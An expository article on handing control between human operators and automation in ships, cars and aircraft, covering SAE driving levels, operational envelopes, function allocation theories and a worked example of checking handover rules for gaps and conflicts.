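# Switching control between humans and automation under conditions both can check

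## What it takes for control to pass safely between a person and a machine

On many ships, cars and aircraft, control passes between a person and a machine, sometimes several times in one trip. Someone has to decide beforehand when control may pass and what happens if the person does not take over. Work on this problem comes from human factors research, which studies how people use equipment, and from formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a design meets its specification. Accident investigators and the regulators of automated cars and ships have also contributed.

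*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) gives the example of a ship crossing sheltered water under automatic control while an operator sits in a remote control centre. In normal traffic the machine navigates. When the traffic becomes too dense, it sends the operator a request to intervene, the signal that a person must take control, and keeps steering while it waits. If the situation worsens and the operator still has not taken over, the ship enters a minimum risk condition. For example, it might stop and hold its position until the operator takes control.

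Dense traffic is a natural place for the limit. Rødseth and colleagues argue that software can model rocks, weather and visibility, but as a rule it cannot know what the person steering another ship will decide once a situation gets complicated, and acting on a guess may be too risky. Their example gives no number for "too dense". *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) shows how a numerical limit could be set. It sorts the ship's situation by visibility and by the closest point of approach, which is how near two ships will come if both hold their course and speed. Collision avoidance starts when that distance falls below one nautical mile.

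### Operator, controller, mode and authority

The operator is the person who controls the vehicle or can take control of it: a pilot, a driver, a ship's officer or someone at a desk on shore. The automated controller is the machine that can perform the control task without the operator for a limited time. Rødseth and colleagues call a ship process autonomous when its makers have designed and verified it to run without human assistance under certain conditions, and a person normally has to take over again when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a ship's bridge may be empty on a calm night but fully crewed when the ship enters port.

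A mode is a state of the system in which its behaviour and its response to inputs follow a particular set of rules. Caps lock is the household example, since the same key gives a different letter when it is on. Ships can have more modes than "human" and "machine". Fjørtoft and Rødseth list five:

- In autonomous execution, the ship follows a program that the operator supplied.
- In autonomous control, the ship may deviate from the plan within limits that the operator has allowed.
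- Under indirect remote control, the operator sends instant changes of plan and the automated controller carries them out.
- Under direct remote control, the operator runs the ship's systems and the automated controller does not interfere.
- The last mode is the minimum risk condition.

An operator who mistakes one mode for another, an error called mode confusion, may give a command that has an unexpected effect.

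Authority is the power to decide or act on a control task at a given moment. Responsibility means answering for the outcome, and a party can have one without the other. Standard J3016, from the engineers' association SAE International (2021), supplies most of the vocabulary for automated driving. It avoids the phrase "the driver has control" because "control" has different meanings in engineering, law and ordinary speech, and saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority.

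In J3016, a person's role is what the design expects of them. A technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. SAE International adds that these roles are technical, not legal, so they do not establish who is liable for a crash.

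### SAE levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (automated driving wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive). Three of them matter most for handovers.

- At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road, reacts to whatever the system misses and supervises it throughout.
- At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its operational design domain (the conditions for which its makers designed it), and a person who need not supervise it must be ready to take over after a request to intervene or an evident breakdown.
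- At Level 4 the system does all the driving within its operational design domain and also brings the vehicle to a minimum risk condition by itself when necessary, so no user has to respond.

Level 3 depends on the handover more than any other level, because safety rests on a person who may be looking elsewhere. SAE International distinguishes monitoring from "receptivity". A person can notice a fire alarm without having monitored it, and a Level 3 user needs only that kind of readiness. The system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues a request to intervene. A Level 4 car may also alert its occupant that the motorway is about to end, but under J3016 this is not a request to intervene, because the car stops safely without help if the occupant is asleep.

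A Level 3 system switches off immediately when the user tells it to, but a Level 4 system may delay, so it can briefly override a person who wants to drive.

### Two senses of "verifiable"

People who ask for verifiable conditions may mean either of two things, and a system can have one without the other.

A condition is verifiable in the operational sense if the person and the machine can each tell, when it matters, whether it holds. For example, the distance at which two ships will pass is verifiable if the ship being controlled has a working radar and the operator can see the result.

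The other sense concerns whether someone can prove during design, before the ship sails, that the rules cover every situation and never conflict. Suppose one rule gives navigation to the automated controller whenever visibility exceeds two nautical miles, and another gives it to the operator whenever more than five ships are nearby. These rules conflict on a clear day in heavy traffic, when both apply, and they have a gap in fog on an empty sea, when neither applies.

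Rødseth and colleagues write the design check in set notation. It is part of their "operational envelope", which describes the operating conditions and who does what in each. O is the set of all states in which the ship should be able to operate. For each function j, such as navigation, M_j1, M_j2 and so on are regions of O, each with one particular division of the work. The rules have no gap if every state in O lies in at least one of these regions, and no conflict if the regions are "disjunct from each other".

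The equation is weaker than the wording it accompanies, because it requires only that the intersection of all the regions for a function be empty. With two regions, the equation and the wording are equivalent. With three, the first and second could overlap while the third lies elsewhere, and the equation would still hold even though some states would have two conflicting allocations. A designer needs the regions to be pairwise disjoint, meaning that M_jk and M_jl share no state whenever k and l differ.

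Even a correct proof covers only the states on the list it uses. If nobody thought to include drifting ice in O, the rules can pass the check without specifying what to do when the ship meets ice. Rødseth and colleagues write that researchers are still working on how to ensure that an envelope is complete.

A rule can easily satisfy one of the two senses and not the other. The rule "the machine navigates in normal traffic and the operator in dense traffic" logically has no gap or conflict, provided that all traffic is one or the other. But nobody can apply it at sea until someone specifies how many ships, at what distance, make traffic dense. Conversely, a system can have precise thresholds and good sensors but no rule for some combination of readings.

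### Four requirements

A safe handover needs four things. This list synthesizes the literature on ships and cars. SAE International and Rødseth and colleagues discuss most of its parts, but neither sets it out in this form.

1. Both parties can observe the conditions on which control changes. If a car's radar fails and only the car's diagnostics register the fault, the driver may go on reading while the car misses what lies ahead.
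2. Every situation has exactly one controller for each task. If the operator believes that the machine is avoiding other ships, and the machine's program leaves that task to the operator, nobody avoids them.
3. The system announces a change early enough. If an officer needs ten minutes to wake, reach the bridge and understand the situation, and the machine can keep the ship safe for only four, then for six minutes nobody can.
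4. There is a defined outcome if the operator does not respond. If the designers specified none, a car whose driver has fainted may simply stop steering when its system reaches its limit.

The words "for each task" in the second requirement matter because people and machines often work at the same time. At Level 2, the system handles steering and speed while the driver watches for hazards. Even detection is partly shared, since SAE International describes a Level 2 system as having limited ability to detect objects and expects the driver to do the rest. If the driver and the system disagree, the driver has authority, and the system switches off as soon as the driver tells it to.

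Passing the set-theoretic check does not guarantee a single controller for each task either. The no-gap rule and the pairwise condition together guarantee one allocation for each state, but Rødseth and colleagues allow a function to belong to the human, to the automation or to both. In one of their examples, navigation belongs to both. A designer who wants a single controller for each task has to divide navigation into its parts, listed in the same paper as track and speed control, object detection and classification, and obstacle avoidance.

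They offer an inequality for the third requirement. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time the automated controller can keep the operation safe without the operator. The response time, T_MR, is the longest time the operator needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The handover is safe only if T_DL is greater than T_MR.

The ship and car literatures differ most on the fourth requirement. In the ship example, the vessel goes into a minimum risk condition if the operator does not take over in time. A Level 3 car may be able to reach one in some places, such as where the lane has an empty shoulder, but SAE International states that this cannot be guaranteed everywhere in the car's operational design domain. Fjørtoft and Rødseth cite a 2019 critique by Inagaki and Sheridan, who wanted SAE either to write an automatic minimum risk condition into Level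 3 or to add a separate level that has one. The 2021 edition of J3016 describes a "failure mitigation strategy", in which the vehicle makes a controlled stop in its path after the user has not responded for a prolonged time. But Inagaki and Sheridan's complaint still seems fair on this point, because J3016 is a classification and imposes no requirements, so a buyer cannot infer from "Level 3" that a given car will do this.

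### Conditions that only one party can check

The first requirement is hard to meet in full because people and machines sense different things. In one example from SAE International, a Level 3 system detects a fault in one of its radar sensors. The driver cannot see the fault, so the system issues a request to intervene, slows down and drives on for several seconds. In another example, a tyre bursts. The driver feels the car pull to one side, takes over at once without waiting for a request, and steers onto the shoulder.

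"Both parties can observe the conditions" therefore requires only that, for each condition, one party can check it and reliably inform the other, who may not be able to sense it directly. The machine informs the person through a request to intervene or a display, and the person usually informs the machine by taking over.

This breaks down when the party that could check has no reason to look. In another of SAE's examples, emergency workers are directing traffic off a motorway after a serious crash. The system issues a request to intervene, and the driver, who can understand what the workers want, steers to the exit. But that works only because the system registered a situation beyond its abilities. Suppose instead that a lone police officer waves the car onto the other side of the road, and the software classifies the officer as a pedestrian and issues no request. The driver could understand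 the gesture but may be reading a newspaper. J3016 doesn't require a Level 3 user to look up, because the user has to respond only to requests and to evident failures of the vehicle.

Sometimes a person and a machine can both see a condition, but only one of them can tell when it requires a change of control. SAE International describes a motorway system that needs clearly visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the system can manage by using its digital map or following the car in front. If they fade for longer, it issues a request to intervene. The driver can also see that the lines have faded, but cannot tell how long the system can manage without them, and so cannot predict when the request will come.

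An operator on shore has a different difficulty, because nearly everything they learn about the ship comes from its own sensors. Fjørtoft and Rødseth propose that the ship send only an overall status, equal to the worst value among its main groups of functions, together with any abnormal readings and their data. They want to avoid slowing the operator's decisions with too much detail. But this leaves the operator with little information to check the ship's assessment against. If a camera overestimates the visibility, the operator and the ship's system will both wrongly treat the condition as met. Sensors on land along the fairway could provide independent measurements. Fjørtoft and Rødseth mention a Norwegian project, IMAT, that set out to examine how much of the ship's sensing such equipment could do.

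## Deciding which tasks belong to the human and which to the machine

Function allocation is the decision about which tasks the operator does, which the automated controller does, and when. Researchers have argued since 1951 about how to make this decision, and their methods can divide the same task differently.

Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation* describes how a Boeing 747-400 crew and the aircraft's computers share the work of a descent. It is the final report of a Georgia Tech project for NASA that ended in 2010, and its contributors include Amy Pritchett, So-Young Kim and Karen Feigh. Suppose an air traffic controller clears the aircraft to descend from its cruising altitude of 31,000 feet to 19,000. Between them, the crew and the automation must record the new altitude, work out where to start down, adjust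 pitch and thrust, keep the speed within limits and level off. The flight management system, a computer that holds the route, calculates the best point to start the descent. The pilot enters the cleared altitude on a panel, where it is both the autopilot's target and a visible reminder for the crew. Only the pilot can extend the speed brakes, because the aircraft has no automatic control for them.

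### Fitts's list and Jordan's objection

The first method compared abilities. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that contained 11 statements about what people and machines did better at the time. As de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint them, people were better at:

- detecting faint light or sound
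- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment

Machines were better at:

- responding quickly and applying great force smoothly
- doing repetitive tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, including calculation
- doing many things at once

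Read literally, the list gives each task to whichever party does it better. In the descent, the machine would calculate the starting point, store the cleared altitude until the next clearance replaced it, and move the controls. The pilot would judge whether the clearance made sense and improvise if it came too late for a normal descent.

In 1963, Jordan accepted that the statements were correct but objected to the comparison itself. He argued that if designers describe a person's work in the same terms as a machine's, they can eventually build a machine to do it, so the method leads them to remove the person. He thought people and machines complement each other, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. A designer who followed Jordan might have the autopilot hold a steady descent while the pilot listens for a change of plan. But Jordan's principle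 does not settle who should calculate the descent's starting point, since both the pilot and the machine can do it.

De Winter and Dodou object that complementarity theories in general don't say explicitly whether to automate a function and are hard to test. They also reject Jordan's paradox, because the Fitts list reserves for people some abilities that nobody could describe mechanically. That reply was stronger in 1951, when the Fitts report gave inductive reasoning as something no machine could do. De Winter and Dodou themselves note that machine learning has since brought it to computers. As machines improve, the list of abilities reserved for people gets shorter, which is the outcome Jordan objected to.

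Their main defence of the list is that it describes well what engineers have usually automated. They treat it as a scientific theory that explains past decisions, and say it isn't meant to guide engineering decisions. That may explain why people still cite it, but it is little help to someone designing a new cockpit.

### Ten levels and four stages

Fitts's method gives each task to either the human or the machine. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten ways for a human and a computer to share a task. The table applies them to choosing where to start the descent.

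| Level | Division of the work | Starting the descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything up to handing over the execution | The pilot picks the point and sets the autopilot |
| 2 | The computer helps by finding options | The computer shows an early, a normal and a late point |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option | It marks the normal point as best |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out | It shows only the normal point, and the pilot decides whether to use it |
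| 5 | The computer acts if the human approves | It starts down when the pilot presses a button |
| 6 | The computer announces its action in plenty of time for the human to stop it | It gives notice of the descent, and the pilot can cancel |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports it | It starts down and informs the pilot |
| 8 | The computer reports only if the human asks | It starts down without a message |
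| 9 | The computer decides whether to report | It informs the pilot only if its program rates the news as important |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all | It may stay at 31,000 feet and give no message |

Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (maritime autonomous surface ships), consider the human effectively in control up to level 6 and the automation in control from level 7. But at level 6, the pilot is in control only if they notice the announcement and have time to respond. A pilot who misses it while talking on the radio has no more control over the start of the descent than a pilot at level 7.

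In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different level:

- **Information acquisition:** instruments measure altitude, speed and wind.
- **Information analysis:** someone or something predicts whether the aircraft will reach 19,000 feet in time.
- **Decision and action selection:** someone or something chooses the starting point and the speed.
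- **Action implementation:** the controls move.

With the four-stage model, a designer can say exactly which parts of a task are automatic. In the "mostly manual" arrangement in Johnson's report, the autopilot still moves the controls, while the pilot does the analysis and selection by calculating targets for altitude, speed and heading and entering them on the panel. A designer could instead let the computer do the analysis and leave only the selection to the pilot. The model can describe both arrangements, but choosing between them requires evidence about how people perform under each.

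### Whether automation replaces work or changes it

Dekker and Woods argued in 2002 that asking "who does what" is a mistake. The question assumes that a machine can take over part of a person's work without changing the rest, an assumption that critics call the "substitution myth". In their view, people and computers have no fixed strengths and weaknesses, because each new machine changes what the person has to be good at. They wanted developers to ask how automated systems can become "team players" that coordinate with people.

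Pilots' experience supports the claim that automation changes the work. According to Johnson, Wiener surveyed pilots of highly automated aircraft in the 1980s, and more than half agreed that automation had not reduced their total workload. They did less with the control column and throttles but had to reprogram the flight management system, often during the approach, when they were already busy. In the descent to 19,000 feet, the automation adds data entry and checking to the pilot's job, and neither would appear on a task list made by watching a pilot fly the descent by hand.

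Lintern replied that researchers who abandon function allocation cannot expect engineers to take them seriously. Sheridan objected that nobody had yet worked out what cooperation between human and machine means in useful terms. These replies are persuasive about the remedy, since a manufacturer has to decide whether to build an automatic speed brake, and the advice to "make it a team player" does not help with that decision. But they do not address the evidence about new work. A designer can accept both sides by adding the new tasks to the list and allocating those too.

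Researchers are still looking for a better method. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, reports the first findings of a systematic review meant to give designers more than descriptions of roles.

### Authority without responsibility

Pilots do much of their checking because the machine has authority over a task while they remain responsible for the outcome. Johnson's report illustrates this with a "highly automated" arrangement that no airline had yet adopted. Controllers would send the clearance by data link straight into the flight management system, and the automation would set the new target altitude and start the descent. The pilot would remain responsible for noticing if the automation had the wrong data or could not meet an altitude restriction. The pilot would also no longer enter the altitude by hand, a step that now gives pilots a chance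 to notice mistakes.

Woods called this the "responsibility-authority double-bind" in 1985. The operator can accept what the machine does or override it, but may lack the information to choose well. Formal authority to override is of little use if the operator just follows the machine. Pritchett wrote in 2001 that this may happen when the operator has too little time or knowledge to check the machine.

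In 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The flight management system was managing the path, but the pilots were still responsible for checking it against the terrain. The chart used a single character for one waypoint, and the flight computer's database used the same character for another. When the controller told the crew to fly directly to one of them, they selected the other, and the aircraft flew into mountainous terrain. Because the confusing label was a separate fault, a better division of tasks might not have prevented the crash.

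The Georgia Tech group turned problems like these into measures for comparing allocations before anyone builds them. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* covers the same eight issues as the NASA report. Stated as requirements, with the quantities that the group's simulations counted where there were such counts, they are:

1. The human's workload should be manageable. The simulations counted the pilot's actions and their total duration.
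2. The allocation should be coherent, so that the human has a clear role and not a scatter of leftover tasks.
3. Authority and responsibility should match. The count here was of monitoring actions that the pilot performs only because they do not.
4. The automation should not interrupt the human unnecessarily. The group counted interruptions per flight.
5. The automation should stay within its boundary conditions. One measure was the time that the aircraft spent more than 400 feet off its planned vertical path.
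6. The human should be able to adapt to circumstances, for example by working differently when busy.
7. The human's work environment should be predictable.
8. The team should achieve its mission. The measures included thrust, time to land and violations of air traffic restrictions.

The group compared four allocations under four scenarios, three styles of pilot behaviour and three limits on how much the pilot could do at once, for 144 combinations in total. The pilots were computer models, so the counts are predictions whose accuracy depends on how well those models represent people. They are still more useful than advice to avoid "clumsy" automation, because a designer can use them to compare two similar designs.

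### Performance when the automation fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, including the rare emergencies. Operators who seldom do a task by hand lose practice and then have to do it when conditions are worst, so they need more training than they did before automation. The Fitts report had raised the same worry in 1951 about pilots who routinely use automatic landing equipment and lose skill at manual landings. It also urged caution about assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it breaks down.

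Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments to study the effects of increasing the degree of automation. They defined a higher degree as a higher level of automation within a stage, automation of a later stage, or both. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, giving tied ranks where the difference in results was not statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, which is +1 if the measured quantity always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

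| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, by hand after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Second task, after a failure | 3 | 0 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine performance but worsened performance after a failure. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, also tended to decline, although it improved in two experiments. The workload result is weak because its test statistic is below the analysis's own critical value.

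Onnasch and colleagues thought the most damaging step was the one from information analysis to action selection. Six experiments compared conditions on either side of that boundary, and the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. This is the study's most useful result for a designer, but it is also one of the least secure, because the −0.90 is an average of values from only two of the six experiments.

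The participants were mostly students, and only three experiments used experts. Laboratory sessions can show that people lose track of a situation while a machine handles it, but they can hardly show the gradual loss of skill that concerned Bainbridge. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that levels and stages are useful in design and that simplifying or elaborating the model can address some of the criticism.

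For the descent, the results favour having the computer predict whether the aircraft will reach 19,000 feet in time and having the pilot choose when to start down. Making that choice gives the pilot a reason to keep following the situation. This division of tasks is probably somewhat less efficient in routine operation, and Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation that gave the benefits without the risk.

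### Fixed and changing allocations

A designer can fix the division of work in advance or let it change during operation. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, largely blames fixed types and levels of automation for the losses of efficiency, performance and safety that researchers have found in automated systems. The meta-analysis shows that the setting that works best in routine operation tends to leave the operator worse prepared for a failure, which makes a fixed setting hard to choose.

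The human can trigger a change in the division of tasks. Miller and Parasuraman (2007) proposed a "playbook" of allocations that the designers define in advance. The operator picks one, as a sports team picks a play. According to Johnson's report, they demonstrated improved performance by a human-machine team. The operator can rehearse each play and knows that the division has changed because he or she ordered the change. But ordering it takes effort, and pilots are most likely to want help when they have little time to reprogram anything.

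The machine can also trigger a change. Wu and colleagues (2008) modelled a system that estimates a driver's workload from the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road, and calculates how long to delay messages on the car's displays. De Winter and Dodou accept that the estimates are precise but question whether they hold outside the laboratory, and they say the same of many newer allocation models. Wu's system changes only the timing of messages, so it is indirect evidence about transfers of control.

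During the 747's descent, the automation can make a change with larger consequences. If an unexpected tailwind pushes the aircraft above its planned path, the automation lowers the nose, which raises the speed. At 10 knots above the planned speed, it displays "DRAG REQUIRED", and the pilot has to extend the speed brakes. If the aircraft still ends up more than 400 feet off the path, the automation switches to holding the airspeed and stops trying to meet the altitude restrictions. This in effect returns that task to the pilot just when it has become difficult, and the pilot must tell the controller.

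These cases are too different to show which trigger gives better results. For a handover that both parties can check, a human trigger has one clear advantage, because the person who orders a change already knows about it, whereas a machine has to announce its changes. But an operator who has fallen asleep cannot order anything, so a system that depends on a human also needs a machine trigger. Every change also makes the operator's work less predictable, and frequent changes could cause enough confusion to cancel out the benefits of flexibility.

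### Whether autonomy comes in degrees

Rødseth and Wennersberg argue that a scale is the wrong way to describe autonomy. They consider a process autonomous under stated conditions if and only if the operator can trust the automation to control it without human attention. Their example is a ship's autopilot that performs the same function in three situations. When there are no obstacles ahead for a sufficient time, it is autonomous. Among obstacles it is only automatic, because someone must keep judging whether to take over. If an anti-collision radar alerts the operator early enough, the autopilot is autonomous among obstacles too.

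Rødseth had earlier taken nearly the opposite view. *Characterization of autonomy in merchant ships* (Rødseth, Nordahl and Hoem, 2018) placed automation and autonomy on a continuum and proposed levels that resemble SAE International's for cars.

Under the newer definition, none of the four cockpit arrangements in Johnson's report is autonomous, because the pilot must keep monitoring even in the "highly automated" one. That label tends to obscure this requirement. SAE International's scale also separates Level 2 from Level 3 by whether the driver must keep monitoring.

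Research on driving partly supports drawing the line there. The 2014 review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* concludes that highly automated driving differs markedly from driving with adaptive cruise control, because only the highly automated car lets the driver attend to other things. But it also found that, with either system, drivers who did other tasks had worse situation awareness than manual drivers. The line therefore marks what a design permits, but some people will look away from the road even when the design doesn't permit it.

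The definition has its own problems. In the open-water example, the operator has checked that the sea is clear, but a plain autopilot cannot raise the alarm if a boat appears. Rødseth and Wennersberg conclude that automation in control must be able to alert the operator in time, so the example fails their test unless something else, such as a timer, calls the operator back. Trust is also a matter of degree rather than yes or no. Any system has some probability of failing, and someone must decide how small that probability has to be before the operator may stop watching.

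A yes-or-no answer also omits details a designer needs. A computer that analyses the descent and one that chooses the starting point are equally non-autonomous if the pilot must supervise both. Yet the meta-analysis suggests, on thin evidence, that the pilot would cope much worse if the computer that chooses failed. Rødseth and Wennersberg recover some of this detail by separately describing how an operator exercises control, from monitoring to direct control, though they concede that their scheme may contain nothing fundamentally new.

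The yes-or-no question works better for handover rules, because an operator needs to know whether it is safe to stop watching. Levels and stages are more useful earlier, when a designer is choosing what to build. Either way, the answer applies only to one task under particular conditions. On the same ship, fire protection may have to be autonomous for the whole voyage, while navigation is autonomous only where the collision warning comes early enough for someone to act.

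## Writing the operating conditions as rules

Once a designer has divided the tasks, someone has to write down the conditions under which each division applies. Car manufacturers do this with an operational design domain, which can include limits on weather, place, time of day, traffic and road features. A system for motorway traffic jams might have the domain "motorways, in daylight, without rain, up to 60 km/h".

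SAE International's definition of the term covers the machine's limits but not the person's duties. A Level 2 system and a Level 3 system could both have this traffic-jam domain, although the driver must watch the road at Level 2 and may read at Level 3. Outside the domain, the driver handles every task by default. That works tolerably in a car, where one person at the wheel drives whenever the system does not. But a ship may have an officer on the bridge, an engineer below and an operator on shore, and a rule that "the human does the rest" doesn't specify which of them does what.

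### From prose to formulas

The definition is also vague about the machine. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) points out that SAE International does not define "operating condition" or "restriction", so two engineering teams can read the same domain differently. Shakeri therefore starts with the operational domain, meaning all the surroundings vehicles may meet, and then marks off the part that suits a particular vehicle.

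The operational domain has attributes, such as road type or the presence of a pedestrian. If there are n attributes and D_1 to D_n are their sets of possible values, the operational domain (OD) is the set of all combinations:

OD = D_1 × D_2 × … × D_n

An ODD specification is a finite list of statements that each compare one attribute with one value, such as "road type = motorway". The ODD contains every combination of attribute values that makes all the statements true. For example, three road types (motorway, regional and rural) and a pedestrian either present or absent give six combinations. If the specification requires a motorway and no pedestrian, the ODD contains only one of the six.

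Shakeri's example shows how easily a rule can change when it is written in symbols. The prose version allows the system to operate on motorways, "where pedestrians are prohibited", at up to 60 km/h. The symbolic version requires that the road type be motorway, that no pedestrian be present, and that the speed be less than 60 km/h. A car travelling at exactly 60 km/h therefore meets the prose rule but not the symbolic one.

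That slip hardly matters on the road, but the one about pedestrians does. If someone gets out of a broken-down car and walks along the motorway, the prose condition still holds, because the law still bans pedestrians there, but the formal condition fails. A car also needs different equipment to check each condition, since it can look up a ban on a map but has to detect a person with its sensors. Writing the rule in symbols forced a choice between "banned" and "absent" that the prose had left open, though it did not make the rule correct.

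A specification also needs a convention for attributes it does not mention. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an unmentioned attribute may take any value, so a specification that omits smoke permits any amount of it. This is reasonable if the designer knows that the sensors work in smoke and dangerous if the designer forgot about smoke, but the formula is the same in both cases.

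Shakeri leaves measurement error and time-dependent conditions to later work, but both matter for handovers. For example, a car that can briefly manage without lane lines needs a rule about how long they have been missing, and a statement that compares one attribute with one value at one moment cannot express that.

### The conditions of two Level 3 cars

Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, went on sale in Germany in 2022 for suitable stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h for a car following another vehicle in the right-hand lane. BMW offered its Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, in the 7 Series from 2024, for speeds up to 60 km/h on motorways with separated carriageways, and advertised that it also worked in the dark.

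Mercedes published a fuller list of conditions for American customers. Neither manufacturer sorted its conditions by who could check them, but who can check each one follows from what a driver can see and what information a car's sensors and maps can provide.

| Condition | Can the driver check it? | Can the car check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed below the limit | Yes, on the speedometer | Yes |
| Moderate to heavy traffic | Yes | Yes |
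| Daylight and clear weather | Yes | Yes |
| No roadworks | Yes, from signs and barriers | Yes, if its map or sensors show them |
| Clear lane markings | Only roughly | Yes |
| An approved stretch of motorway | Only that it is a motorway | Yes, from its map and position |
| Driver visible to the cabin camera | Only roughly | Yes |

The driver and the car can both check the first three conditions, so a driver who sees dusk falling can expect to take over soon. Only the car can reliably check the last three. A driver can see white lines but can't tell whether they are clear enough for the software, and may not know that the approved stretch ends at the next junction.

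The car can check every condition on the list, at least in part. This is to be expected, because it cannot block activation or request help over a condition it has no way to check. Roadworks come closest to being a condition only the driver can check, because the map will not include cones set out an hour ago, and the driver may recognise the site before the software does.

Both manufacturers withdrew their systems in 2026. The newspaper Handelsblatt reported in January that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class because demand was modest and production costs were high. The narrow conditions probably contributed to the weak demand, since drivers who are rarely in slow, heavy motorway traffic in daylight have little use for such a system. The reported reasons were commercial, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the handovers were unsafe.

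### From the machine's limits to an operational envelope

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl proposed the operational envelope because they expected people and machines to keep sharing control of ships. A ship costs far more than a car and can do more damage, so its owner can more easily justify paying staff on shore to supervise it. Most merchant ships are also slow and have room to manoeuvre, so an operator is more likely to understand a situation before acting.

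The envelope consists of a state space, O, and a function mapping. The state space contains external conditions, such as traffic density and wind, and internal ones, such as the state of the engine and sensors. Some of these are simple constraints; for example, the ship may sail only in daylight. The function mapping assigns each task to humans or automation in each region of the state space. In one example from Rødseth and colleagues, automation runs energy production under specified wind and engine conditions, while people handle the cargo.

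According to a footnote in the *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023), the envelope in the technical specification ISO/TS 23860 is inspired by the ODD but also includes operation under human control. A ship can therefore leave the conditions its automation can handle and still be in a part of its envelope where the operator has the task. The minimum risk conditions lie outside the envelope, in what Rødseth and colleagues call the fallback space.

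### A worked example

An imaginary ship has two state variables: the number of other ships within five nautical miles, from 0 to 20, and visibility in nautical miles. The designer has to assign two tasks, detecting other ships and avoiding them.

The machine handles detection when up to 10 ships are nearby, and the operator handles it when there are 11 or more. The number of ships is always a whole number, so the rule always assigns detection to exactly one of them.

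For avoidance, the designer writes three rules:

- **Rule A:** the machine avoids other ships if there are at most five nearby and visibility is at least two miles.
- **Rule B:** the operator avoids them if there are five or more nearby.
- **Rule C:** the operator avoids them if visibility is below one mile.

Each rule sounds sensible, but a table of all the cases shows two faults.

| Ships nearby | Visibility below 1 mile | From 1 to just under 2 miles | 2 miles or more |
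|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Operator (C) | **Nobody** | Machine (A) |
| 5 | Operator (B and C) | Operator (B) | **Machine (A) and operator (B)** |
| 6 to 20 | Operator (B and C) | Operator (B) | Operator (B) |

No rule applies when three ships are nearby in light mist. Rules A and B both apply when exactly five ships are nearby on a clear day, but they assign control to different controllers.

The equation that Rødseth and colleagues print misses this conflict. Rule A requires at least two miles of visibility and rule C requires less than one, so no state can satisfy all three rules, and the equation holds:

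M_1 ∩ M_2 ∩ M_3 = ∅

The pairwise condition detects it:

M_k ∩ M_l = ∅ whenever k ≠ l

This fails for rules A and B, because both cover the state with five ships and three miles of visibility. It also fails for rules B and C, which overlap in fog with five or more ships. The second overlap is harmless for now, since both rules give control to the operator. But it becomes a conflict if someone later buys a better radar and rewrites rule C to give the machine control in fog.

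To repair the rules, the designer can lower the limit in rule A to four ships and confine rule C to the cases that the other two do not cover:

- **Rule A:** the machine avoids other ships if there are at most four nearby and visibility is at least two miles.
- **Rule B:** the operator avoids them if there are five or more nearby.
- **Rule C:** the operator avoids them if there are at most four nearby and visibility is below two miles.

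Every state now has exactly one controller for avoidance. Mathematics was enough to find the faults but not to choose the repair. The designer could have given the machine control in light mist instead, and only testing the ship could show whether that would be safe.

The check also treats each task separately. With seven ships nearby, the machine detects them and the operator avoids them, and both sets of rules pass. But the operator then depends on the machine to detect every ship. The equations don't cover whether two assignments work well together, so the designer has to study operators to find out whether this division is bad.

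### What static rules leave out

Another weakness of the repaired rules is that rule B assigns avoidance to the operator as soon as a fifth ship comes within five miles, although the operator may need several minutes to get ready. In their sheltered-water example, Rødseth and colleagues use a separate state diagram to keep the machine in control during the wait, but such a diagram would contradict rule B, which assigns avoidance to the operator in that same state.

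Traffic can also hover around the limit. If one ship keeps crossing the five-mile line, the count alternates between four and five, and control of avoidance switches between the machine and the operator each time. The designer could prevent this by having the operator take over at five ships and the machine resume only at three. But then, with four ships on a clear day, the machine is in control if the count has risen from three, and the operator is in control if it has fallen from five. The designer therefore has to add the current mode to the state variables and repeat both checks.

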